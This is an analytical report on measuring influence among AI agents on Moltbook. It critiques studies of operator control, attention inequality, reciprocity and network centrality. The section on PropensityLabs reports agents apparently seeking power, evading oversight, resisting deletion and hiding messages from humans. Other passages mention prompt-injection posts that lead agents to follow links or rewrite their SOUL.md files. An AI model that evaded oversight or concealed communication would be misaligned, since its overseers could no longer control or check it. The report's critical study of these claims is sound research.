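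The shutdown can also inflate an account's CoV. An account that posted every four hours before and after it, with six gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, has a CoV of about 1.4, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. Li does not mention removing the shutdown from the calculation. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap, and this probably includes many of the accounts that returned within six hours. The 87.7% could therefore be partly an artifact of the formula. And since every operator had to reconnect by hand, a quick return may only mean that the operator was paying attention.

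Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods are almost 68 hours apart, but Lewis quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, when the site would have been offline according to Li's times.

The result about the six themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify four of the accounts that first posted these themes, and none was clearly autonomous. But only 26.5% of all classified accounts were clearly autonomous, so four picked at random would include no clearly autonomous account about 29% of the time.

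Li fitted the half-life to features of the text such as word counts, which don't measure influence. In human-prompted threads, length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 two levels down, and in autonomous threads it fell from 113 to 22. Replies are shorter than posts, whoever started the thread. An agent that had just done everything requested in a post could also reply in two words.

Five days later Li released a version that covers 55,932 accounts but requires at least five posts to classify one, which ruled out 82% of them. The autonomous share fell to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose to 54.8%. The half-life became 0.58 levels for human-prompted threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones, and Li now attributes the decline mainly to both kinds of thread converging on a similar style. The four busy accounts had almost stopped commenting. Their comments were more varied than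 those of a typical account, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

The most damaging change is in the checks on the method. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have promotional content and owners with no followers on X. Neither association holds in the later version, so Li relies mainly on the shutdown. But the later version explains the shutdown in two incompatible ways. In one passage human-operated accounts return first, and in another the regular accounts resume before human operators return. Li notes that the work was done under extreme time pressure and may contain errors.

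The study is still useful evidence that people were behind some of the behavior that looked spontaneous. It does not give a reliable figure for how much, and it cannot show how much of an account's influence came from the agent rather than the operator.

### Why counting accounts misleads

In early February Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 accounts each, Fortune reported. That average is misleading because Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, according to The Daily Wire. Without those accounts the average would be about 59. *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026), published on the anonymous site The AI Times, adds that his OpenClaw agent registered the 500,000 accounts in a single run.

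When Moltbook was claiming 1.5 million agents, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* put the total number of posts at just over 124,000, so most registered accounts had never posted.

One person with many accounts can make influence look much larger than it is. For example, 250 of the 300 accounts that adopted the status-report template might belong to one operator. If she saw the template and told all her agents to use it, its inventor persuaded only one person to adopt it 250 times. If she also runs the inventor's account, those 250 agents were just following instructions from the person behind the template.

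Removing one account at a time would miss much of her influence, just as it missed the joint power of the three code reviewers. So the test has to remove all of an operator's accounts together, and any measure of concentration should group accounts by owner.

### When an agent loses its memory or changes its model

Credit on Moltbook tends to go to well-known names. In January an account called AI-Noon introduced other agents to *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying is authentic, and suggested it as a model of error correction. A more prominent account, eudaemon_0, took up the idea, and others began applying it to software and memory files. Lewis found 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that used the word. Of these, 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0, 34 mentioned AI-Noon, and 69% mentioned neither. Mentions are only a rough sign of credit, but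 anyone who measured influence by counting them would almost entirely miss AI-Noon, which seems to have started the trend.

A reputation can also attract impostors. An account called SHAKEAI falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with it, and eudaemon_0 denied it six minutes later.

The instance that wrote the denial was probably not the one that had earned the reputation. One of eudaemon_0's posts describes its author as "a new process wearing a dead process's memories like a hand-me-down jacket". The name, the files and whatever other agents had stored about eudaemon_0 carried over from one instance to the next.

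If harbour_clerk lost its memory files, agents that trust the name would probably keep helping it for a while. It would lose any power that depended on what it knew, such as which agents owed it a favor. It might also break promises it no longer had on record, which would gradually damage its reputation. Replacing the model would preserve the reputation and the records, though the new model might argue less well.

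If the operator replaced the model, the memory and SOUL.md together, the name would keep some of its power, but a different agent would be using it. A newspaper can likewise keep its readers for some time after its owner and whole staff have changed. Whether the power has lasted depends on how others respond to the name, while whether the agent has lasted depends on how much of the model, memory and instructions has survived.

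There is little evidence on whether power belongs to the account, the model or the human operator in practice. Wilson and colleagues wiped the memory of two agents before every session. One posted in 11 communities, compared with 4 for a similar agent that kept its memory. The other posted in 5, compared with 8 for its counterpart. These results point in opposite directions and come from only one agent per setting, so they are weak evidence about the effect of memory. The researchers also did not measure whether other agents treated the two wiped agents differently.

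Account names may not hold much lasting power on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that influence was concentrated only briefly and that no account remained a hub. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) urges caution about studies that follow accounts over time, including its own, and notes that its researchers had not checked whether an account kept a consistent style from post to post.

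### How much operators control

One view is that all the power belongs to the operator. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the operator's files determine what the agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, so the agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. The operator can also change the model, use the account's reputation for a different purpose, or shut the agent down. This view fits an agent that posts what its operator tells it to post.

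Attributing an agent's power to its human operator makes much less sense when the agent acts faster than anyone could follow. In eleven days, eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken its operator about 52 hours, or nearly five hours a day. She may have chosen its interest in security, but she is unlikely to have approved each of its replies. *When Agents Talk* acknowledges that some operators give their agents wide latitude.

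Agents may also move away from their instructions, though the evidence that Moltbook changes its agents is mixed. Some agents can edit their own SOUL.md, which Wilson and colleagues blocked in their experiment because an agent's personality had drifted in an earlier case. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents strayed from their assigned roles and shifted toward content that won upvotes. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found only modest drift and no sign that feedback shaped what agents wrote.

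Even clear drift would not prove that the agent had taken over from its operator, because loose control by the operator can let others hold power as well as the agent. If upvotes pull the agent toward certain topics, the accounts that vote are partly steering it. An attacker whose malicious post gets the agent to rewrite SOUL.md is also steering it.

Both readings can be right about one agent, as they were for the one that recruited testers overnight. If an operator's own records included when she saw each request and when other agents acted on it, one could count the requests she had a chance to stop and see how far each reading applies.

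## Attention and replies as measures of influence

Most studies of influence on Moltbook start from the counts the site publishes for each post and account, because outsiders don't have an operator's records of who saw a request and when. These counts measure attention, meaning what an agent receives from others. An agent can attract a lot of attention without changing what anyone does, as with the account whose 5,000 upvotes per post had no effect on which note-taking tool its readers installed.

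### What each count records

| Measure | What other agents did | How it can rise without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | Sent a command approving a post or comment | The site's checklist includes upvoting |
| Followers | Chose to see more of an account's posts | They may never visit the site again |
| Comments received | Wrote something under a post | One agent can comment many times |
| Reply rate (share of posts or comments with at least one reply) | Answered at least once | One automatic reply is enough |
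| Thread depth (steps from a post down to a comment) | Answered one another's answers | Two agents can keep thanking each other |
| Reciprocity (share of links that are returned) | Answered an account that had answered them | An exchange of greetings is enough |

*Let There Be Claws* points out that Moltbook publishes how many upvotes a post has but not which accounts cast them. Outsiders can't tell, then, which votes came from accounts run by the same operator. Comments show which account wrote them, but an objection raises the comment count as much as praise does.

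Downvotes are rare on Moltbook. Of the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo and colleagues analyzed, only 0.31% were downvotes, whereas *Form Without Function* cites 10 to 20% as typical of Reddit. A Moltbook post that most readers thought was bad would look much like one that nobody read.

### The Gini coefficient

Researchers usually summarize how unevenly a community distributes attention with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every account receives the same amount, and it approaches 1 as a single account receives everything. For $n$ accounts that receive $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with a total of $T$,

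$$G = \frac{1}{2nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|$$

Suppose five accounts receive 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 upvotes. Four pairs of accounts differ by 1, two by 7, two by 8, and two don't differ, so the differences add up to 34. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 68, and divides by $2nT = 2 \times 5 \times 10 = 100$, so the Gini coefficient is 0.68.

If five more accounts register and receive nothing, the differences between pairs add up to 84, or 168 when each pair is counted twice, and $2nT$ becomes 200. The coefficient rises to 0.84, even though the existing accounts still receive the same amounts.

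This effect could be large on Moltbook. If attention had a Gini coefficient of 0.5 among the 184,909 accounts that De Marzo and colleagues observed posting or commenting, it would be about 0.97 among all 2.92 million accounts that the site listed in October. A Gini coefficient is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which accounts it covers.

Scarce votes also push it up. If ten accounts share three upvotes, even the most equal division leaves seven accounts with none, and the coefficient can't fall below 0.7. Di Ciocco and colleagues met this problem when they measured how widely each account spread its comments across communities. They subtracted the lowest attainable value, $G^*$, and rescaled the rest:

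$$\hat{G} = \frac{G - G^*}{1 - G^*}$$

If three upvotes go to three different accounts, $G = G^* = 0.7$ and the corrected figure is zero. The correction would matter a lot for votes on Moltbook comments. *Form Without Function* found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, so the uncorrected coefficient for comments must be at least 0.973, even if every other comment had exactly one upvote.

The coefficient also doesn't show which accounts are at the top. If the account with 8 upvotes swapped places each day with one that had none, the coefficient would still be 0.68 every day. This matters because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that no account on the site remained a hub.

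### How uneven attention was

*Let There Be Claws* covers the 15,083 accounts observed posting or commenting in the site's first twelve days. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for posts written, so the accounts differed far more in the attention they received than in how much they posted. The top 1% received 97.0% of the upvotes.

The gap is probably wider than these two figures suggest. The published posting coefficient of 0.601 seems to include the 4,891 accounts that only commented, because the study's counts of accounts by number of posts imply a coefficient of roughly 0.4 among accounts that posted at least once. Leaving out the comment-only accounts would barely change the upvote figure.

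A handful of accounts produced much of the inequality. Without the top 16, the upvote coefficient falls to 0.837. One post had 886,840 upvotes, nearly five times the number of accounts that De Marzo and colleagues saw post or comment in eight months. Either several hundred thousand accounts voted without ever writing anything, or the upvotes came from something other than agents' approval. Gal Nagli registered 500,000 accounts, which shows how easily a script could have created the voters.

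Accounts that posted early also received more upvotes. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. Early upvotes may have attracted more upvotes, as they can among people. *Form Without Function* cites a randomized experiment by Muchnik and colleagues in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. But early accounts also faced fewer competitors and had more days to collect votes, and *Let There Be Claws* could not separate these explanations.

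Replies were much less concentrated than upvotes, almost all of which went to about 150 accounts. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, which used data up to 2 February, counted how many different accounts had replied to each account. The top 10%, or about 1,700 accounts, received nearly half the total.

### Upvotes, comments and followers

The October 2026 revision of De Marzo and colleagues' study shows that upvotes and comments also grow at different rates. Across about 4.2 million posts, the average number of upvotes rose with the number of comments roughly as

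$$\text{upvotes} \propto \text{comments}^{0.79}$$

A post with ten times as many comments therefore had about 6.2 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, where the exponent is close to 1, it would have about ten times as many.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the gap: large discussions might attract more downvotes, upvotes might stop before comments do, votes might depend on the author's standing, or arguments might draw replies without approval. None of these explained it. For example, when they compared posts at the same age, from two hours to three days, the exponent stayed between 0.66 and 0.68. Ranking agents by comments can therefore give a different order from ranking them by upvotes, for reasons nobody has yet identified.

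They also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put posts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. A post's upvotes had a correlation of 0.483 with its author's karma, 0.459 with the author's followers and 0.321 with the number of comments. The correlation with karma is partly circular, because past upvotes add to karma. The correlation with followers might mean that agents respond to a familiar name, but an agent's personal feed also includes posts by the accounts it follows, so more agents may simply have seen the posts of authors with many followers.

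A large following can be a poor guide to influence among people too. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) compared users' follower counts with how often others retweeted or mentioned them. The users with the most followers were not necessarily the most retweeted or mentioned. Retweeting a post at least requires someone to do something with it. The Moltbook correlation is only between followers and upvotes, which are both forms of attention, so even a higher correlation would be weaker evidence of influence than the Twitter comparison.

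### What the replies contain

A comment is better evidence of influence if it shows that its writer took something from the post. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found few signs of this in Moltbook's first three and a half days. The mean depth of the 115,031 comments was 1.07, where a direct comment on a post has depth 1, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and one template beginning "this hits different" appeared 1,557 times.

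An account could receive 200 copies of that template as comments without influencing any of the agents or scripts that posted them, if they would have pasted the same words under any post. The speed of the comments is another reason to doubt that they show influence, since half of the posts that received a comment got their first one within 24 seconds.

*Form Without Function* reports similar results from later data. A trained classifier classified 64.6% of comments as neither supporting, opposing nor developing the posts above them. The paper also found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads. It cites figures showing that authors on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40% of theirs.

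The share of posts that get any reply depends heavily on the period. In Holtz's data, 94.6% of posts had at least one comment. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, covered nine days and found that only 44.9% did, and De Marzo and colleagues' figures for eight months give 44%. Posts averaged about 8.3 comments in Holtz's data but 2.5 in Zhang and colleagues', so the lower share of posts with replies doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less persuasive in the first nine days.

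Studies also define thread depth differently. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum depth of 4 and Holtz reports 5, but the two results agree because Zhang and colleagues count a direct comment as depth 0. De Marzo and colleagues measured the deepest branch of each discussion with at least 25 comments. The median was 3, and only 13.2% of these discussions consisted entirely of direct comments. A few agents may carry on an exchange in a thread where nearly everyone else comments only once.

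Thread depth could still miss the most influential posts. If a hundred agents read a post's advice and change their settings without replying, the thread has no depth.

### Why reciprocity figures disagree

Published figures for reciprocity on Moltbook differ by a factor of almost 20:

| Study | Period | What it counted | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Replies to posts and comments | 19.7% |
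| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | Interaction pairs | 4.1% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 12 days | Top-level comments, at most 100 per post | 1.0% |
| *Form Without Function* | 40 days | Interactions, with some nested replies missing | 3.3% |

One source of confusion is whether to count links or pairs. Holtz and *Let There Be Claws* divide the number of returned links by the number of all links. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, divides the number of pairs connected in both directions by the number of pairs connected at all. In the small network of A, B and C, reciprocity was 2/3 by links, but it is 1/2 by pairs, because A and B answered each other and A and C did not. In general, if $p$ is the figure by pairs, the figure by links is

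$$r = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Holtz's network had 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of accounts, so 6,899 pairs must have had links in both directions. This means that 19.7% of links were reciprocated, but only 10.9% of pairs had links in both directions. If Zhang and colleagues' 4.1% is a share of pairs, the equivalent share of links is 7.9%. Counting links instead of pairs can therefore raise a result by a factor of at most two, which is not enough to explain the differences in the table.

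The choice of comments matters more, because counting only top-level comments leaves out post authors' replies to their commenters. Holtz's data contain roughly 8,000 replies to other comments. Removing them could eliminate most of the 6,899 mutual pairs, so the top-level rule in *Let There Be Claws* probably accounts for much of its lower figure. The paper's limit of 100 comments per post would remove others.

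The effect of a longer period is harder to predict. It gives accounts more time to answer each other, but on Moltbook it also adds many accounts that commented once and never came back.

All four figures are low compared with reciprocity on human platforms, for which *Form Without Function* cites 22 to 60% and Holtz cites 30 to 70%. But *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) explains that reciprocity must also be compared with what chance would produce in a network of the same size. If links were random, the probability that any link was returned would equal the share of all possible links that exist. That share is 0.2% in Holtz's network, about a hundredth of the reciprocity he found. It is about 0.06% in *Let There Be Claws*, so even 1.0% reciprocity is well above chance.

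Comparing the real network with a random one is a weak test, because a random network has no accounts with huge audiences. *Structural Divergence* used a stricter test, shuffling the links but keeping each account's number of incoming and outgoing links the same. It found fewer mutual patterns among groups of three accounts in the real network than in the shuffled ones.

Large audiences also limit reciprocity. *Reciprocity in Social Networks with Capacity Constraints* (2014) found reciprocity ranging from zero in the file-sharing network Gnutella to 90% on the discussion site Slashdot, and compared each network's reciprocity with the maximum it could have reached. *Let There Be Claws* reports that a Moltbook account called Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 accounts but commented on posts by only 12. The account could therefore have returned at most 12 of the 288 links, or about 4%.

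Reciprocity helps distinguish conversation from broadcasting, but a broadcaster may have more influence than anyone in the conversation. A newspaper columnist, for example, can sway thousands of readers without answering their letters. Reciprocity also doesn't show how much of its advice Senator_Tommy's readers followed.

### Faults in the site's own counts

Some of Moltbook's largest comment counts came partly from faults in the site. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* found posts that had stayed near the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days, although the ranking formula in the public code should have moved older posts down. Agents that fetched the list on each visit kept reading the same posts and commenting on them again. Many of these posts showed between 43,000 and more than 113,000 comments.

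Upvotes had a different fault, in that a second upvote from the same account canceled the first. An agent that commented on and upvoted the same post on each of six visits would add six comments and no upvotes. A seventh visit would bring the totals to seven comments and one upvote. The voting fault therefore reduced upvote counts, while the stuck list inflated comment counts.

De Marzo and colleagues offer four explanations for why upvotes grow more slowly than comments. None of them covers repeat visits, which might also contribute. But De Marzo and colleagues had excluded posts on which a few accounts wrote most of the comments, which would have removed those most affected by repeat visits.

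An account with an old post on the stuck list would also have kept collecting comments, however good the newer posts were. Cryptocurrency spam filled the main forum so quickly that a new post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute. Zenity Labs estimated that a post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in that time to reach the top ten.

Zenity's researchers also ran a test campaign, which showed that posts written for the purpose could get other people's agents to follow a link.

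Researchers can correct for some of this by counting commenters instead of comments, so that the agent with seven comments counts once. Dividing by the number of agents that loaded the post would be even better, because it would distinguish a persuasive post from one that was stuck at the top. Only the site's owner could supply that number.

### Do power-seeking agents win influence?

The best-known claim about influence on Moltbook depends on upvotes. PropensityLabs, in *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, defines power seeking as an AI system's tendency to try to gain or keep influence in ways its designers did not intend. It had a Gemini language model read the 1,000 most upvoted posts and flag those that fitted one of five categories:

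- governance capture (55 posts): proposals to change the site's rules or structure so that agents have more authority;
- resource seeking (16): attempts to get API access, moderator rights, control of submolts, or karma;
- autonomy seeking (8): attempts to reduce human oversight or get round the site's checks;
- self-preservation (7): ways for an account to resist bans or deletion;
- concealment (7): codes and other ways to communicate without humans understanding.

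The model flagged 93 posts by 65 authors, who made up 0.52% of all authors on the site and had received 64.3% of all upvotes. PropensityLabs concluded that power-seeking agents had disproportionate influence.

Much of that contrast comes from the choice of posts. Everyone who wrote one of the 1,000 most upvoted posts is popular by definition, and popular accounts have nearly all the upvotes on this site. Suppose 500 authors wrote those posts and held 95% of the site's upvotes. Then 65 of those authors chosen at random, regardless of whether they sought power, would make up 0.52% of all authors but hold on average about 12% of all upvotes, more than 20 times their share of authors.

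The reported 64.3% is much higher than 12%, but the flagged posts may account for little of it. Those posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the other posts in the sample. If that is a ratio of averages, the 93 posts received about 13% of the sample's upvotes and no more than that share of the whole site's, so their authors must have earned most of their upvotes with posts that the model did not flag. If it is a ratio of medians, one or two flagged posts with very many upvotes could account for the whole result.

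Comparing flagged with unflagged posts gives better evidence, because both groups had to meet the same standard of popularity. Flagged posts also had about twice as many comments as unflagged ones, and came from accounts with about twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers. But one account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, so its following may explain part of the difference. The flagged categories also include attempts to accumulate karma, and a post may get more upvotes simply because it asks for them.

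Even a sound comparison within the top 1,000 posts would leave out the power-seeking posts that ranked lower. Power-seeking posts made up 9.3% of the top 1,000, but the study does not report their share of all posts on the site. If that share was 5%, they were more likely than other posts to reach the top 1,000, and if it was 15%, they were less likely.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using 137,000 posts, although they studied attacks rather than power seeking. Posts written to manipulate or hijack other agents had scores six times as high as normal posts and 2.1 times as many comments. But this group included the site's four top posts, and upvotes are so concentrated that those four could largely determine the group's average score.

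PropensityLabs also tested whether agents exposed to power-seeking posts tended to imitate them, which would be a closer measure of influence than upvotes. It reports in one sentence, without figures, that this did not seem to be true so far.

In *Humans on Moltbook*, PropensityLabs then estimated whether people or AIs had written the posts. It combined a language model's judgment of style, weighted at 70%, with statistics such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. People had probably written two thirds of the 1,000 posts, including 54 of the 93 flagged as power-seeking. Posts that looked AI-written were 1.43 times as likely to be flagged as those that looked human-written. Apparent AIs also wrote 52% of the comments on flagged posts, compared with under 40% on the others.

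The follow-up does not report testing the method on posts whose authors were known. It acknowledges that a person could have used AI to write a post, or told an agent to seek power. If the estimate is roughly right, though, most of the "power-seeking agents" in the title were people, and many of the upvotes show how popular those people's posts were.

To settle the question, researchers would need a random sample of all posts, including those with no upvotes. If 2% of posts were power-seeking, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 200. Whoever labels the posts should not see the author or the votes. The researchers could then compare posts at the same age. They could also compare each author's power-seeking posts with that author's other posts, so that one account's popularity could not produce the difference.

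If power-seeking posts still did better, that would show they attract more attention. Senator_Tommy used its posts to recruit for a group called "The Coalition". To find out whether Senator_Tommy had influence, a researcher would have to count the agents that joined, or did something else it asked, and would not have done so otherwise.

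## Position in the interaction network as a measure of power

Two Moltbook accounts that each receive comments from 300 others might differ greatly in their chances of influencing anyone, for example if one account's commenters are agents that hundreds of others answer and the other's are scripts that nobody answers. Researchers capture this difference with centrality measures, which score each account by its position in the whole network. Each measure is based on a different theory of where power comes from.

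### Four measures on a network of three agents

In the example of A, B and C, B and C commented on A's post, and A replied to B. If each link counts once, the network has the links B → A, C → A and A → B.

In-degree is the number of accounts that responded to a given account. To compare networks of different sizes, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, divided it by the number of other accounts:

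$$C_{\text{in}}(v) = \frac{k_v^{\text{in}}}{|V| - 1}$$

A scores 2/2 = 1, B scores 1/2 and C scores 0. In theory, power comes from being addressed by many others. The textbook chapter *Centrality and power* explains this with a star-shaped network, in which the person in the center has six partners who are connected only to that person. If one partner refuses to trade, the person in the center can turn to the other five, but the partner has nobody else. On Moltbook, however, an agent that stops answering a popular account can answer thousands of others. A high in-degree therefore shows that the popular account has alternatives, but not that its commenters lack them.

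PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, also takes account of who is responding. Each account divides its own score equally among the accounts it responded to:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{|V|} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{k_u^{\text{out}}}$$

Here $k_u^{\text{out}}$ is the number of accounts that $u$ responded to, and $d$ is usually 0.85. The scores, which add up to 1, are 0.49 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.05 for C. B has only one responder but scores nearly as high as A, because that responder is A and A's whole share goes to B. If A had also replied to C, B's score would fall to 0.26. The theory is that being addressed by important agents gives an agent power.

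The first term of the formula gives every account a minimum score. Without it, C would score zero because nobody answered it, and its comment would add nothing to A's score. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, warn that an older measure, eigenvector centrality, does not suit directed networks in which some members receive no links. This applies to Moltbook, where many accounts get no replies.

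Hub and authority scores separate giving links from receiving them:

$$a_v = \sum_{u \to v} h_u \qquad h_v = \sum_{v \to u} a_u$$

A good authority receives links from good hubs, and a good hub links to good authorities. The calculation starts with every score at 1, then applies the two formulas repeatedly, rescaling the results each time. In the example, A gets all the authority, and B and C share the hub score equally. B's authority shrinks to zero because its only responder, A, is a poor hub that answered nobody else. In theory, an authority has power because links lead to it, while a hub has power because it gathers links that others may follow. *Let There Be Claws* found that the leading hubs and leading authorities on Moltbook were different accounts.

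Betweenness measures how often an account lies on the shortest paths between others:

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number that pass through $v$. The only path from C to B runs through A, so A scores 1 and the others score 0. Since influence runs against the arrows, an idea of B's could reach C through A. A go-between could hold the idea back or change it.

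| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree (as a share of the other accounts) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Authority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Betweenness | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is almost as important as A by PageRank but has no importance by authority score. A researcher therefore has to know how influence might travel before choosing a measure. Betweenness makes sense in a work group where the coder and the tester can communicate only through the planner, but less so on a public forum, where C can read B's post without A's help.

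### When important contacts are a disadvantage

PageRank rewards an agent for having important contacts. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, pointed out that in bargaining they can be a disadvantage, because someone with many other partners has little need of you. He proposed a single formula that covers both situations:

$$c = \alpha (I - \beta R)^{-1} R\mathbf{1}$$

$R$ is a table with a 1 wherever two agents have a link and a 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The constant $\alpha$ only rescales the scores. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula means that each contact adds 1 to an agent's score, plus $\beta$ times the contact's own score:

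$$c_i = \sum_j R_{ij}(1 + \beta c_j)$$

Take five agents in a line, A–B–C–D–E, where each can deal only with its neighbors. By symmetry, A and E have the same score, and so do B and D. With $\beta = 0.2$,

$$c_A = 1 + 0.2c_B, \qquad c_B = 2 + 0.2(c_A + c_C), \qquad c_C = 2 + 0.4c_B$$

Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives $c_B = 2.6 + 0.12c_B$, so $c_B = 2.95$. The other scores follow from it. Changing the sign of $\beta$ reverses the order of B and C:

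| $\beta$ | A and E | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 2.95 | 3.18 |
| −0.2 | 0.68 | 1.59 | 1.36 |

When $\beta$ is zero, only the number of contacts matters, so B, C and D tie. When $\beta$ is positive, C benefits from having two well-connected neighbors, while one of B's neighbors is at the end of the line. When $\beta$ is negative, B benefits because A has no other contact, and C loses power because B and D each have another agent to deal with.

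A positive $\beta$ can also represent the probability that an agent passes a message on to any given contact. If C sends a message to both its neighbors, and each receiver passes it to each of its contacts with probability 0.2, the network carries 3.18 transmissions on average. A negative $\beta$ has no such interpretation. The size of $\beta$ is also limited, because the sum over longer and longer chains of contacts must converge. For this line, $\beta$ must lie between about −0.58 and 0.58.

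Bonacich also applied the formula to chains of command, counting only links from superiors to subordinates. Suppose a planner directs one coordinator, which directs two coders. The coordinator scores 2 and the planner scores $1 + 2\beta$. The planner ranks higher only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, which means that the coordinator passes on more than half of the orders it receives. A critic of an earlier measure had complained that it would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president. Bonacich replied that this happens only if the measure leaves out what the president's subordinates can do.

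### What happened when people bargained

Bonacich was responding to experiments by Cook, Emerson and colleagues (1983), who had people bargain in networks like the line of five. Two neighbors who reached a deal divided 24 points, but each person could join only one negotiation per round. People could also make some trades worth only 8 points, which Bonacich left out of his calculation.

Being central did not get C the best terms. People in B's and D's positions averaged 13.97 of the 24 points when they traded with C, which left C with 10.03. They averaged 15.43 against the people at the ends. In computer simulations their advantage was larger, at 16.96 points against C and 17.94 against the ends.

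B could always fall back on A, who had nobody else to trade with, and D could do the same with E. If both did so, C earned nothing from the 24-point trades that round. C therefore had to offer B or D a better deal than A or E did. Although C was the most central person, the others depended on B and D.

This explanation assumes that people change their demands in response to what happens to them. *Actors Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* tested this in five networks. People who kept getting deals generally asked for more, and those who were left out generally asked for less. The two reactions differed in strength and depended on the person's experience and the type of network. A strong position may therefore take time to produce better terms.

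Bonacich's formula with a negative $\beta$ puts the positions in the right order. It also captures C doing better than the people at the ends, which Cook and colleagues had not expected. But Bonacich chose the sign of $\beta$ after seeing the results. For a seven-person network, his formula gave the same scores whatever the value of $\beta$, and he matched the results only by changing how the outermost positions counted. The experiments are good evidence that the most central position is not always the one others depend on most, but weaker evidence for this formula.

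In Bonacich and Rodan's *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, Bonacich argues that the sign of $\beta$ should depend on what passes along the links. It should be positive for information or status, which people can gain from well-connected contacts, and negative where people can exploit neighbors who lack alternatives. Competition alone does not make it negative, because a college football team rises in the rankings by playing highly ranked opponents. Rodan replies that in some networks, especially dense ones, the two signs produce almost the same scores. In those networks, if scores calculated with a negative $\beta$ predict success, scores calculated with a positive $\beta$ will too, so the result cannot show which theory is right.

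A positive $\beta$ mostly suits comments on Moltbook, since an agent that answers one post can still answer another. A testing agent that can take only one job at a time is more like the people in the experiments. A coding agent whose tester works for nobody else is in a better position than one that has to compete for testers, even if the second is connected to more agents.

Even then, the bargaining results may not carry over completely. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared people who agreed on terms with people who did things for each other without an agreement. It predicted that the second group would use their power less, and its experiment partly supported this. Agents that help one another on a forum seldom negotiate first. The participants in these studies were also people with a stake in the outcome, whereas an assistant model might accept any request, whatever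 other options it has.

### The most central accounts on Moltbook

Li and colleagues analyzed data from Moltbook's first week, up to 4 February 2026. Their network has 22,021 accounts and 209,504 links, and the average shortest path between accounts is 2.39 steps. The median account has 5 links, incoming and outgoing combined, but one account has 16,879, or about 8% of all links. That account must have been mainly a commenter, because even the account with the highest PageRank received responses from only 1,244 others.

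The account at the top was eudaemon_0, with a PageRank of 0.0133. This is about 290 times the average for the network. The ten highest accounts held 7.3% of the total between them, so they were very prominent but did not come close to dominating the network. These are some of the ten:

| Account | PageRank | Accounts that responded to it | Accounts it responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| eudaemon_0 | 0.0133 | 1,244 | 2,368 |
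| MoltReg | 0.0105 | 873 | 141 |
| Dominus | 0.0102 | 681 | 484 |
| Senator_Tommy | 0.0062 | 643 | 300 |
| SelfOrigin | 0.0060 | 752 | 2 |

SelfOrigin had more responders than Dominus but a much lower PageRank, so its responders must have had lower scores or divided their scores among more accounts.

Senator_Tommy's apparent role in the network depends heavily on how a link is defined. *Let There Be Claws* counted only top-level comments and found that it responded to just 12 accounts, which made it look like a broadcaster. Li and colleagues' definition, which also included replies to comments, made it look like a participant in conversations. They found that it responded to 300 accounts over a shorter period, probably mainly because they counted those replies.

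The profiles of some prominent accounts on Moltbook suggest that agents gain influence by being useful. MoltReg, for example, described itself as a single interface to various tools, and eudaemon_0 described itself as a guide to the site. But these descriptions don't show why others responded. Cryptocurrency promoters and comedians can also attract attention, and nobody compared accounts like MoltReg and eudaemon_0 with equally useful ones that remained obscure.

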